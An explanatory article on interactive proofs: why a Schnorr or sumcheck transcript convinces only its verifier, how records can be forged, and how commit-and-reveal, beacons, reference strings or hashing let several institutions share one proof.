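# Passing on the conviction of an interactive proof: why a transcript convinces only its verifier, and how the Fiat–Shamir transform makes proofs public

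## What an interactive proof is and why the verifier believes it

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions that it picks at random, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects. Cryptographers use such proofs when the prover has something the verifier lacks, such as a secret key that the prover will not show, or enough computing power for a calculation that the verifier could never repeat. The idea dates from 1985, and digital signatures and many blockchain systems now depend on methods derived from it.

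An interactive proof convinces the party that asked the questions, but it may not convince anyone else. This matters to institutions that want to rely on each other's checks. The best-known remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which computes the questions with a hash function so that anyone can check the finished proof. To judge that remedy, we first need to understand the purpose of the random questions.

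The *statement* is the exact public claim, including every public value it mentions. Examples are "I know the private key that belongs to this public key" and "this AI model, run on this input, gives this output". The *witness* is the secret information that makes the statement true, such as the private key or the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). A *challenge* is a random value that the verifier sends after the prover has committed to a message. The *transcript* is the full record of the messages and challenges in one session.

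### Where the idea came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, started from two ways of communicating a proof. Anyone whose proof is "written down in a book" must answer all possible questions in advance. A lecturer explaining the same proof in class can wait for the questions, which is much easier. The first kind of proof was already formalized by the class NP, which covers statements that, when true, have a short written proof that a computer can check quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier toss coins and question the prover, accepting a small probability of error in return.

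Their definition has two conditions. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with very high probability (in both examples below, with certainty). *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no strategy lets a prover make the verifier accept with more than a small probability. The *soundness error* is the greatest chance that the verifier accepts a false statement.

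Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, required the error to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the length n of the statement grows. Other definitions require only an error below 1/3. The choice matters little, because repeating the protocol reduces the error. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography, gives the example of a protocol for proving that two networks are the same up to relabelling. One run has a soundness error of 1/2, and k runs in a row reduce it to 1/2^k, so after twenty runs a cheating prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

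The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that without coin tosses, interactive proofs can establish exactly what ordinary written proofs can. This is because the prover could then predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand, and that script is itself a written proof.

In the 1985 paper's first example, the prover wants to show that a number x is not a square modulo m, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the remainder x on division by m. The verifier picks a random r, tosses a coin, and sends r² on heads or x·r² on tails. If x is a non-square, only heads produces a square, so a sufficiently powerful prover can report how the coin fell. If x is a square, both cases produce random squares and the prover can only guess, so a false claim survives n tosses with probability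 1/2^n.

This protocol works only if the verifier hides its coin tosses. In the same year, Babai's *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (1985) proposed a model in which the verifier hides nothing. Babai called the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin. Arthur's messages are just his coin tosses, so Merlin sees them all. According to Babai and Moran (1988), the aim was to find a class only slightly larger than NP that contained certain problems about groups of matrices. Goldwasser and Sipser soon proved that any statement provable with hidden coins is also provable with open ones, using two extra messages.

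In a protocol of Babai's kind, called a *public-coin protocol*, the verifier sends only fresh random values and keeps no secrets. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, the verifier's decision depends only on those values, the prover's messages and the public input. Anyone who holds the transcript can therefore redo the verifier's arithmetic. The next two protocols are both public-coin.

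### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, wanted a way for a smart card to prove its identity with very little computation. He built on a protocol by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf. The prover shows that it knows a secret exponent without revealing it.

Take arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The successive powers of g = 2 are then

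2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

and after the eleventh they start again. Mathematicians say that 2 has order 11, and it follows that exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7. Its public key is y = 2^7, which is 13. With numbers this small anyone can find the 7 by counting along the list. With large ones, nobody knows a practical way to get from y back to x, a task known as the discrete logarithm problem. Schnorr's 1991 proposal used a modulus of at least 512 bits and an order of at least 140 bits, and he already expected that the modulus would soon have to grow.

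One honest session goes like this:

1. The prover picks a random number r = 5, keeps it secret, and sends the first message a = 2^5 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10 and sends it. Here it is c = 3.
3. The prover sends the answer z = r + c·x = 5 + 21 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that g^z = a·y^c. On the left, 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^3 is 12 modulo 23, and 9 · 12 = 108, which is 16. Since 16 = 16, it accepts.

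Villar (2025) writes the equation this way in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes*. Schnorr publishes the inverse of y as the key, which only moves a sign. An honest prover always passes, because g^(r + cx) equals g^r · (g^x)^c. Informally, the answer 4 does not reveal the secret, because it is the sum of c·x and a random r that the verifier never sees.

The protocol is sound because anyone able to answer two different challenges to the same first message can calculate the secret. Suppose a prover has sent a = 9 and could answer challenge 3 with z = 4 and challenge 8 with z = 6. Both answers have the form r + c·x with the same r, so subtracting one from the other removes r and leaves 2 = 5x modulo 11, which gives x = 7. A prover that cannot calculate the secret can therefore answer at most one of the eleven possible challenges to its first message. It can prepare for one by guessing the challenge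 and building a first message to suit the guess, so its chance of success is 1/11.

Real challenges come from a much larger range. If the challenge has t bits, the guesser succeeds with probability 1/2^t, and Schnorr suggested t = 72 for signatures and at least 40 for live identification. He proved that guessing is close to the best a cheat can do. His proof turns any prover that succeeds more than twice as often as a guesser into an algorithm that computes the secret in roughly the prover's running time divided by its success rate.

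The prover must convince the verifier that it *knows* an x with 2^x = 13. Proving that such an x exists is not enough, because 13 is on the list of powers whoever the prover is. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) illustrates the difference with a password. Alice has published the password's hash, and Bob needs to know that she has a matching password, since he gains nothing from learning that one exists. A protocol that establishes this is a *proof of knowledge*, and Schnorr's protocol qualifies because of the calculation with two answers.

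### The sumcheck protocol with small numbers

The second example involves no secret. The prover has done a long calculation, and the verifier wants to trust the result without redoing the work.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, developed the technique for checking the permanent of a matrix, a quantity that is very hard to compute. The result surprised theorists, who had generally believed that interactive proofs could reach little further than NP. Shamir then used the same technique to show that they reach every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Babai and Fortnow, as well as Shamir, reworked the method to count the solutions of logical formulas, which leads to the version for sums below, called sumcheck. Sumcheck is also used in engineering today. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*,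 argues that it is what makes the fastest SNARKs, short proofs of a computation that anyone can check, so fast.

Work modulo 97 and take the polynomial

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2 + 3.

The prover claims that the values of f over the four inputs made of zeros and ones add up to 16. This is true, since f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 3, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 6. The verifier could add these four numbers itself. With thirty variables, it would have to add more than a billion numbers, whereas the protocol would take thirty short rounds and one evaluation of f.

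The steps follow the order in the lecture slides of Katz, in *ZK Proofs*.

**Round 1.** The prover leaves the first variable open, sums over the second, and sends g1(X) = f(X,0) + f(X,1) = 4X + 6. The verifier checks that g1 is a straight line, as it should be for this f, and that g1(0) + g1(1) = 6 + 10 = 16. It then sends a random challenge, 5, and computes g1(5) = 26. The claim about four values of f has become a claim about two, f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 26.

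In **round 2**, the prover sends g2(X) = f(5,X) = 10X + 8. The verifier checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = 8 + 18 = 26, sends the random challenge 7, and computes g2(7) = 78.

**Final check.** One value is left, and the verifier works it out alone: f(5,7) = 5 + 70 + 3 = 78. It accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 17 instead. It cannot send the true line 4X + 6, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 16 and the verifier would reject. It has to send some other line, for instance 5X + 6, whose values 6 and 11 add up to 17. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. If the challenge happens to be 0, which has a chance of 1 in 97, the false claim turns into a true one and the prover can be honest from there on. After any other challenge, the prover still has a false claim to defend and faces the same problem in round 2.

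| | Claim of 16 (true) | Claim of 17 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| First line sent | 4X + 6 | 5X + 6 |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Second line sent | 10X + 8 | 9X + 11 |
| Its value at the challenge 7 | 78 | 74 |
| f(5,7), computed by the verifier | 78 | 78 |
| Result | accept | reject |

In the second round, the false line 9X + 11 meets the true line 10X + 8 only at X = 3, so the cheat again has one lucky challenge out of 97. Choosing other false lines may change which challenges are lucky but cannot add any. With at most one lucky challenge in each of the two rounds, the cheat escapes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

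The same argument works for polynomials of higher degree, but a cheating prover has more chances to get lucky. Lund and colleagues use the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most r agree in at most r points, so up to r challenges in each round can let the prover escape detection. A larger modulus offsets this by making those challenges less likely to come up. According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the soundness error of such protocols is less than 1/2^60 in practice.

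Sumcheck alone does not hide secret information, as the standards initiative ZKProof (2020) notes. Each line the prover sends gives the verifier some information about f. This is harmless here because f is public, but a system with a secret witness needs an additional way to hide it.

### Proofs and arguments

The bound of 2/97 depends only on how often two lines can meet, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which makes sumcheck a *proof* in the strict sense.

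An *argument* gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. Convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one would take exorbitant computing power, as Thaler's textbook puts it. The weaker guarantee usually comes from using a *hash function*, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. Schnorr defines the two properties that matter. A hash function is one-way if it is infeasible to work back from nearly any output to an input, and collision-free if it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output.

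A prover can use such a function to make a *commitment*, a short value that fixes data without revealing them. The prover appends a long random string to a file, hashes the result and sends the hash. Later it can open the commitment by showing the file and the string. Until then the verifier learns nothing useful about the file, because the random string prevents it from testing guesses. The prover cannot swap the file for another, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash. Such inputs exist, since there are far more possible files than hash values, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find one. A protocol that relies on this commitment is therefore an argument.

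Most large systems are in that position. In a SNARK, as Thaler describes it, the prover first commits to a witness and then proves that the committed witness is valid. Even if the second step is as sound as sumcheck, the whole system is no more secure than the commitment. Practitioners still tend to call the result a proof. An institution that expects to rely on one for decades should ask whether it has a proof or an argument, because an argument can stop being convincing when somebody breaks the cryptography it depends on.

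In Schnorr's protocol, a prover with unlimited power could compute x from y and pass every time. The verifier would still be right to believe that this prover knows x, but it could not infer from this that the prover owns the key.

### Message first, challenge second

Without the secret, a prover in Schnorr's protocol can answer only one in eleven challenges, and a false line in sumcheck survives only one in 97. These odds hold only because the prover has to choose its message before it knows the challenge. If the prover in Schnorr's protocol knew that the challenge would be 3, it could build a first message to fit without knowing x. If the prover in sumcheck knew that the challenge would be 5, it could send a false line that takes the correct value, 26, at that point. Villar states that a proof of Schnorr's type guarantees nothing if the challenge may come before the first message.

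This is also why the verifier does not have to trust the prover, or even know what program the prover is running. It need only "trust the randomness of its own coin tosses", as Goldwasser and colleagues put it. But Babai and Moran wrote in 1988 that because the verifier has to toss the coins, it is difficult for third parties to accept the outcome.

The verifier in the Schnorr session believes the prover because it received the commitment 9 before it drew the challenge 3. The equation 2^4 = 9 · 13^3 holds modulo 23 whichever number came first.

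## Testing whether a recorded session would convince anyone else

The verifier's record of the Schnorr session consists of three numbers: the first message 9, the challenge 3 and the answer 4. A colleague who receives them can repeat the check and will find that it holds, but cannot tell from the numbers whether the 9 came before the 3.

The test is whether someone with a realistic amount of computing and luck could produce the record if the statement were false, or if the prover had never taken part. If so, the record alone gives a third party no reason to believe the statement.

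The statement being proved determines which half of the question matters. For sumcheck, only the first half matters, because whether a sum equals 16 doesn't depend on who added it up. "I know the private key" is a claim about the prover, so a record that could have been produced without the prover is no evidence for it.

Some records pass the test easily. If a prover shows that 91 is not prime by sending the factors 7 and 13, anyone can multiply them to check the claim, no matter who wrote the record or when. The records of Schnorr's protocol and of sumcheck fail, for different reasons.

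### Records that the verifier can write alone

In an honest Schnorr session the first message comes first. A forger works backwards. With the numbers used before (modulus 23, g = 2, public key y = 13), the steps are these:

1. Choose the challenge c = 3 and the answer z = 9.
2. Work out which first message fits them. The check is g^z = a·y^c. On the left, 2^9 is 6. On the right, 13^3 is 12, so a must satisfy 6 = 12a, and the solution is a = 12.
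3. Write the numbers down in the usual order: 12, 3, 9.

A third party who checks this record finds 6 on the left and 12 · 12 = 144 on the right, which also reduces to 6. The forger never used the secret exponent 7, and the key's owner may not know the record exists.

Statistical tests can't expose the forgery either. There are eleven possible challenges and eleven possible answers, and each pair fits exactly one first message, so there are 121 acceptable records. An honest session produces each of them with probability 1/121, and so does a forger who picks the challenge and the answer at random. In *On Σ-protocols*, Damgård (2010) makes the same observation for numbers of realistic size. Because the two distributions are identical, nobody can tell a real record from a forged one, however much computing power they have.

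A procedure that produces such records without the witness is a *simulator*, and cryptographers use simulators to define zero knowledge. Rotem's *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* calls a protocol *zero knowledge* if every efficient strategy a verifier might follow has a matching efficient simulator. The simulator receives only the statement, and its output must be indistinguishable, by any efficient test, from what that verifier would see in a real session, including the verifier's own coin tosses. A verifier who could have produced the whole record alone has gained nothing from the session except its own conviction. This protects the prover's secret but also makes the record worthless as evidence. A proof is *non-transferable* if it convinces its verifier but gives that verifier nothing that would convince others.

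*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, tells this as a story about a cave. The entrance forks into left and right passages, and a hidden door at the far end connects them. The door opens to magic words. Mick Ali, who knows the words, walks down one of the passages unseen. A television reporter then comes to the fork, flips a coin and calls out the side on which Mick must emerge. They film this forty times, and Mick succeeds every time. Someone without the words would do so with probability 1/2^40, which is less than one in a trillion.

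A rival reporter hires an actor who looks like Mick but does not know the words. About half of the scenes go wrong, so the reporter cuts them and keeps filming until forty good ones remain. In court, the judges cannot tell the two tapes apart. The first reporter had good reason to believe Mick, but "could not pass his conviction on" to the judges or to the television audience.

### Records that prover and verifier fake together

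A sumcheck record would not convince anyone else, because a prover who knows a challenge in advance can produce an acceptable record for a false sum. This holds even though sumcheck hides nothing and an honest record contains partial sums that the verifier could not have computed itself.

Take the earlier polynomial, whose values add up to 16, and a prover who claims 17 and knows that the first challenge will be 5. It needs a line that passes two tests. The values at 0 and 1 must add up to 17, or the verifier will reject at once. The value at 5 must be 26, which is the value of the true line, so that the prover has a true claim to defend from then on. If the line is pX + q, the two conditions are

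p + 2q = 17 and 5p + q = 26.

Modulo 97, the solution is p = 47 and q = 82, so the prover sends g1 = 47X + 82. Its values at 0 and 1 are 82 and 129, which sum to 211, or 17 modulo 97. Its value at 5 is 317, or 26 modulo 97. In the second round the prover sends the honest line 10X + 8, which passes the check for any challenge. If the challenge is 7, the verifier computes 78 on both sides and accepts. Anyone who checks the record afterwards will find that every step is correct and that the record appears to prove the sum is 17.

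The same trick works for any false sum, and for every first challenge except 49. (Modulo 97, the number 49 is one half, and the value of a line at one half is always half the sum of its values at 0 and 1.)

A forger who fixes all the challenges beforehand can write down almost any lines that pass the checks on their sums, adjusting only the last one so that it agrees with f at the final point. This takes about as much work as the verifier does in an honest session, and does not require the prover's computing power, so a verifier could also forge a record alone. Unlike a Schnorr forgery, this record differs from an honest one, because its lines are not the true partial sums. But only someone who could compute those sums, and therefore didn't need the proof, would notice the difference.

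In the cave version, Quisquater and colleagues describe a reporter and an actor who agree beforehand on a list of forty lefts and rights. The reporter pretends to choose, and the actor gets every scene right without knowing the magic words. This forgery needs no editing, so the pair can film it in one take. It also works for a cave with a million million passages, where a forger who relied on lucky scenes would almost never get one.

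In any protocol that depends on its challenges, at least one false statement has an acceptable record if the prover knows all the challenges in advance. Otherwise, an acceptable record would be an ordinary written proof, and the protocol wouldn't need challenges.

Philosophers of mathematics have argued about the same problem where no secrets or cryptography are involved. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, asks why mathematicians refuse to accept proofs that rest on random trials, even when the chance of error is tiny. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, shows that a number n is very probably prime. The author draws random numbers below n and does a quick calculation with each. A prime passes every time, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of the numbers the author might draw. After a hundred passes, the author can be practically certain that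 n is prime. A reader who sees only the list of a hundred numbers has to trust that the author drew them at random and didn't choose ones that pass.

An author who selects the numbers used in the test can make a composite number look prime. For example, 91 is 7 · 13, but it passes the test with 18 of the 90 numbers below it, including 9, 10, 12 and 16. An author could present those four as random draws and appear to show that 91 is prime without making any mistake in the arithmetic. Easwaran considers fixing one list for everybody, such as the digits of π, but finds that this doesn't solve the problem, because an author who cannot choose the list may still be free to choose an n that happens to pass with it.

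Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can draw their own numbers and run the test themselves. The argument can then convince them even if the author's list is worthless as evidence. This is a good answer for primality, because anyone can run the test alone. But in an interactive proof, readers who draw their own challenges need the prover to answer them, so each reader needs a new session.

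### How a verifier can convince an outsider

A verifier who wants evidence to show others can hash the prover's first message and send the result as the challenge, instead of the random challenge the protocol requires. The prover doesn't notice, because the output of a good hash function looks random. The verifier can then publish the record, and anyone can recompute the hash to check the challenge.

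The backwards forgery now works only by chance. A forger who chooses the challenge and answer first, then computes the first message from them, needs that message's hash to equal the chosen challenge. With eleven possible challenges, this happens about once in eleven attempts. With the 72-bit challenges that Schnorr suggested for signatures, the forger should expect to need about 2^72 attempts. A verifier and a prover who conspire without knowing the secret key face the same odds. The record is therefore good evidence that whoever answered the challenge knew the secret key.

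Monnerat, Pasini and Vaudenay (2009) raise this concern about electronic passports in *Efficient Deniable Authentication for Signatures*. A passport's chip stores the holder's name, date of birth and photograph, together with the issuing state's digital signature. A dishonest border office could keep the signature and sell it along with the data. Holders could then not deny their date of birth as they could deny gossip about their age, because it would carry an official signature. Monnerat and colleagues therefore want the chip to prove that it holds a valid signature without showing it. They note that an earlier proposal for doing this was secure only if verifiers were honest, since a dishonest verifier could use a hash function to obtain a transferable proof.

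An outsider can also take part while the session is running. The verifier passes the prover's first message to the outsider, forwards the outsider's challenge to the prover, and brings back the answer. Because the outsider chose the challenge after seeing the first message, it has the same grounds for belief as a verifier who dealt with the prover directly. In *Parallel Divertibility of Proofs of Knowledge*, Chen, Damgård and Pedersen point out that anyone can transfer any proof of this kind to one outsider by forwarding messages. The prover therefore never knows whom it is convincing. Earlier researchers had turned the idea into an attack called mafia fraud, in which a person in the middle relays the messages of an identification protocol and passes for the prover.

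Relaying to two outsiders at once is much harder. Suppose the protocol has many rounds with one-bit challenges, and the two outsiders toss their coins independently. In about half of the rounds they ask for different answers, but the prover gives only one. If the relay could supply both, it could calculate the prover's secret from them, just as two answers to the same first message revealed the 7 in Schnorr's protocol. Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy avoids this problem. Over forty rounds, a relay's chance of satisfying both outsiders is about 1/2^40.

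The theorem assumes that the outsiders act independently. Two outsiders who agree on a common challenge count as one, and the relay can serve them both. The result is also weaker for protocols with a single large challenge, like Schnorr's. It covers only relays that disguise the messages so that nobody can match those at one end with those at the other, and it shows only that such a relay cannot succeed nearly every time.

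A proof has *offline* non-transferability if the verifier has nothing that would convince others once the session is over. It has *online* non-transferability if the verifier cannot convince an outsider even while the session is running. Monnerat and colleagues aim only for the offline kind in passports. To get both, the prover would have to rely on a registered public key for each verifier, as in designated-verifier proofs, which the named verifier could have forged. But a passport can check the keys only of countries that have an agreement with its home state, so its holder would have this protection only in those countries.

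### Honest and dishonest verifiers in Schnorr's protocol

The simulator for Schnorr's protocol picks its challenge at random, as an honest verifier does, so it does not produce the records of a verifier who computes the challenge by hashing the prover's first message. Cryptographers call the protocol *honest-verifier zero-knowledge*, meaning that a simulator exists for a verifier who follows the rules.

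To imitate a verifier who breaks the protocol's rules, a simulator can run the verifier's program by trial and error. It guesses the challenge, builds a first message to suit the guess, and feeds that message to the program. If the program returns a different challenge, the simulator resets it and tries again. The rival reporter's editing works the same way. With one-bit challenges, each round takes two attempts on average, so when such rounds are run one after another, even a verifier who computes challenges by hashing gets no transcript that would convince anyone else. With a challenge of t bits, the simulator needs about 2^t attempts, and Damgård notes that the method fails for this reason.

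A cleverer simulator might still have existed, but in 2025 Rotem ruled out two broad classes. One is *black-box* simulators, which may run the verifier's program as often as they like but may not look inside it. If such a simulator worked against every verifier, it would also work against one that computes its challenge by hashing the first message. It could then produce records with such challenges from the public key alone. But cryptographers already knew how to extract the secret key from any program that can make such records, provided that they treat the hash function as truly random. Applying that method to the simulator would give an efficient way to calculate secret keys from public ones, so no such simulator can exist if the discrete logarithm problem is hard.

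The other class consists of *generic* simulators, which work in any suitable number system without exploiting how its elements are written. Rotem proves that Schnorr's protocol has none of these either. Any simulator that does exist would have to use both the inner workings of the verifier's program and the particular number system, and Rotem considers such a simulator unlikely.

A verifier that chooses its challenges by hashing certainly gains evidence that it can show to others. According to Damgård, nobody knows whether any efficient strategy lets a dishonest verifier learn the secret key, even over many sessions.

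Rotem's argument also implies, more generally, that if a protocol remains sound when a hash supplies the challenges and has a black-box simulator against every verifier, then anyone could efficiently decide whether the statement is true without a prover. For statements that are hard to decide, a designer who relies on black-box simulators must therefore choose between a protocol that hashing can make publicly checkable and one whose sessions leave no verifier with usable evidence.

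You can't tell from the name "zero knowledge" whether a designer made sessions convincing to outsiders, because publicly checkable proofs often have that name too. Pass discusses why in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*. Someone who receives a proof in a single message can forward it to convince others, which they could not do before. Such a proof still meets the definition of zero knowledge because the simulator in the security analysis may choose the outputs of the hash function, or other public values that everyone relies on, although no real verifier can. Pass calls a protocol *deniable* only if the verifier could run the simulator itself. A proof can keep the witness secret and still be easy to pass on, so a buyer who needs sessions to stay private should ask whether the verifier could run the simulator.

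### Who can rely on the record

A proof convinces only those who know that the prover could not predict the challenges, which explains both the forgeries and the exceptions. The verifier knows this because it drew the challenges, and an outsider who supplied them live knows it for the same reason. A reader of a hashed record knows it after recomputing the hash.

Everyone else has to take the verifier's word. Rotem remarks that outside observers of a public-coin protocol can be convinced if they trust the verifier to draw its messages properly. They must trust that the verifier did not make up the record or share its challenges with the prover in advance, and that the prover could not predict the verifier's random number generator. Two institutions that already rely on each other's laboratory reports may find this acceptable, but they would still be relying on the verifier's testimony, and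 the mathematics in the record adds nothing to it.

Extra documentation gives an outsider only limited assurance. A live video of the session, or a trusted timestamp on each message, shows that the first message came before the challenge. It does not show that the prover didn't already know the challenge, since the prover and verifier could have agreed on it the day before. If the prover signs the whole record, the verifier cannot have forged it alone. But the signature does not support a claim such as "the sum is 17", because a prover who knew the first challenge in advance would be willing to sign 47X + 82.

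## Choosing how several institutions are to be convinced

Suppose a company claims to know the sum of a public formula over a billion inputs, and thirty institutions want to be sure it is right. The company can prove the sum with the sumcheck protocol in thirty rounds. One session takes its computers an hour, and the soundness error is 1/2^60.

Each institution needs a reason to believe that the company could not foresee the challenges, and the method chosen determines whom it has to trust. The institutions can each hold a separate session with the company, generate the challenges jointly, or take them from a public source. They can also rely on a random string fixed in advance, or let the company compute the challenges with a hash function.

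### A separate session for each institution

If the company runs the protocol thirty times, once with each institution, each institution draws its own challenges and has to trust only its own random number generator. Even if the other 29 were all working for the company, they could not affect that institution's verdict.

This takes the company thirty hours of computing, and another hour whenever a new institution asks. If the company goes out of business, nobody new can be convinced. A prover with a secret must also start each session with a new first message. Otherwise, in Schnorr's protocol, two institutions that sent different challenges could pool the answers and calculate the secret.

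Separate sessions also give a cheat thirty chances. In the small sumcheck example modulo 97, a false sum has about a 2% chance of surviving one session. Over thirty sessions, the chance that at least one institution accepts it is about 46%, although the chance that all thirty do is negligible. This matters if a single mistaken acceptance does damage, for example when one bank can grant a loan alone. If the error per session is 1/2^60, thirty attempts make no practical difference.

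### Drawing the challenges together

The institutions can instead hold one session and toss coins jointly, by a method called commit and reveal. Each round goes like this:

1. Every institution picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The company sends its message for the round.
3. The institutions open their commitments and add up the numbers. The total, reduced to the range of possible challenges, is the challenge.

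If every institution opens its commitment, the total is random as long as at least one of them picked its number at random and kept it secret until step 3, because the others had to fix their numbers without knowing it. An institution that took part can therefore rely on its own number. An institution that did not take part has to trust that at least one of the thirty was honest, which is easier than trusting a single verifier. The order of the steps also protects a prover with secrets. A verifier collecting evidence for outsiders would make the challenge a hash of the prover's message, but the institutions cannot do this because they commit before they see that message.

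*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses commit and reveal between two parties. It proposes a device that monitors an AI data centre's traffic on behalf of a rival state. Network packets contain fields that can hold almost any value, so the centre's owner could hide messages in them. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could also hide messages in them. Each side therefore supplies its own number generator, and the device combines the two outputs after both sides have committed. The generators produce numbers in bulk ahead of time so that no packet has to wait.

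Each commitment should include the name of the institution that made it. Otherwise a dishonest institution can publish a copy of someone else's commitment, wait for the owner to open it, and then open the copy in the same way. If the institutions combine their numbers with XOR, the copied number cancels out the original.

A harder problem arises in step 3, because whoever opens last already knows all the other numbers. For example, in Schnorr's protocol with its eleven possible challenges, a cheating prover who does not know the secret sends the first message 12, which it has prepared for the challenge 3. Institutions A, B and C have committed to 6, 8 and 5, and C is secretly working for the prover.

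A and B open their commitments, and their numbers add up to 6 + 8 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. C's number would bring the total to 19, or 8 modulo 11, and the prover would fail. So C reports a computer fault and doesn't open its commitment. If the rules require carrying on without the missing number, the challenge is 3 and the prover passes.

C could only choose between two challenges, but this doubled the prover's chance of cheating successfully from 1/11 to 2/11. Several colluders who open last can choose which of them stay silent, so three who have committed to 1, 2 and 4 can reach eight of the eleven challenges. In general, k colluders multiply a cheat's chances by at most 2^k.

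How much this matters depends on the size of the challenges. With one-bit challenges, a single colluder who commits to 1 can reverse any coin toss by staying silent, but it would have to do this in about half the rounds, and people would notice. With large challenges, the damage is small. Even if 29 of the thirty institutions collude, the error in the company's proof rises only from 1/2^60 to 1/2^31, or about one in two billion.

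A better rule is to exclude any institution that fails to open and to repeat the draw with new numbers. Each refusal then gives the colluders one extra draw but removes one of them, so 29 colluders get at most 29 extra draws. The drawback is that an honest institution is also excluded if its computer fails. Abandoning the session would be worse, since any participant could then block the proof. Cleve proved in 1986 that no rule can remove all bias if half of the parties may be dishonest.

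### Waiting for a public beacon

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The company commits to its message, gets an independent service to timestamp the commitment, and uses the beacon's next number as the challenge. None of the thirty institutions has to be online. One that joins years later can check that the commitment was timestamped before the beacon published the number.

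The institutions now have to trust two outsiders. The beacon's operator must not pick numbers to suit the company or show them to it early, and the timestamping service must not backdate. If either helps the company cheat, the company can deceive all thirty institutions and any that join later. Combining several beacons makes the institutions less dependent on any one operator, but the operators must commit to their numbers before any of them publishes, because otherwise the last to publish can choose the total.

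A prover can also cheat by preparing spare commitments, even if the beacon is honest. If there are eleven possible challenges, it can timestamp eleven first messages, each prepared for a different challenge, and later show only the one that fits. Because nothing in that record is false, the institutions should make the prover announce in advance, in a public register, which commitment and which beacon number will count.

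Protocols with many rounds are slow with a beacon, because the prover must send each message before the beacon publishes the next challenge. If the beacon publishes once a minute, thirty rounds take at least half an hour.

### A random string fixed in advance

In 1988, Blum, Feldman and Micali showed how to avoid the waiting. If the prover and verifier share a random string that neither of them chose, the prover can give a zero-knowledge proof in a single message. Cryptographers call this string a *common reference string*.

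The string can't replace the challenges of an ordinary protocol, because a cheat would know them in advance. The proof needs a different design, in which very few strings allow a proof of anything false. Suppose that, for each false statement of n bits, a random string allows a proof of it with probability at most 1/2^(2n). There are 2^n statements of n bits, so the chance that the string allows a proof of any false one is at most 2^n · 1/2^(2n), or 1/2^n. For almost every string, then, no proof of a false statement exists, however long a cheat searches.

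Some zkSNARKs (SNARKs that also hide the witness) need a string with a special structure, which somebody must compute from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can make verifiers accept proofs of false statements, so the procedure is called a *trusted setup*.

Several institutions can share the task so that none of them knows the secret. Using the earlier numbers modulo 23, the first institution picks 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8. The second picks 5 and publishes 8^5 = 16. The combined secret is 3 · 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. With realistically large numbers, neither could work it out alone. Once all thirty have taken a turn, the secret is safe if at least one has deleted its number.

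An institution that joins later has to believe that one of the thirty did so. It cannot check, because a proof forged with the secret looks just like a genuine one. Colluders in a joint draw can affect one session, while a leaked setup secret undermines every later proof that uses the same string.

### Comparing the routes for thirty institutions

With a hash function, the company computes the challenges itself and nobody else has to draw anything. The table includes this option for comparison.

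| Route | Whom or what each institution trusts | Company's work | Who must be online | Late joiners | One colluding party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | Its own random numbers | 30 hours | Company and one institution at a time | Need a new session | Affects only its own verdict |
| Joint draw | Its own number | 1 hour and 30 draws | Company and all 30 | Must trust one of the 30 | At most doubles a cheat's chances |
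| Beacon | Beacon operator and timestamping service | 1 hour and 30 waits | Company and both services | Can check the record | An operator can deceive everyone |
| Fixed string | Whoever made the string | One proof of a different design | Nobody after the setup | Can check the proof | Harmless if another contributor was honest |
| Hash | The hash function | About 1 hour | Nobody | Can check the proof | No effect, since nobody else draws |

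Separate sessions work well when there are only a few institutions, they distrust one another, and the proof takes little work to repeat. A joint draw works for a fixed group that can meet at an agreed time. If the company expects other institutions to join later, it needs a method that leaves a record they can check, and the institutions then have to accept an operator, a setup or a hash function.

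### Inspecting nuclear warheads

In nuclear disarmament, an inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner (the host) cannot let anyone learn how it works. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains a solution with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts their marbles. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the two totals are equal. If Alice had prepared one unequal pair to hide a difference between the bags, there would be only a 1/10 chance that Bob left that pair for last.

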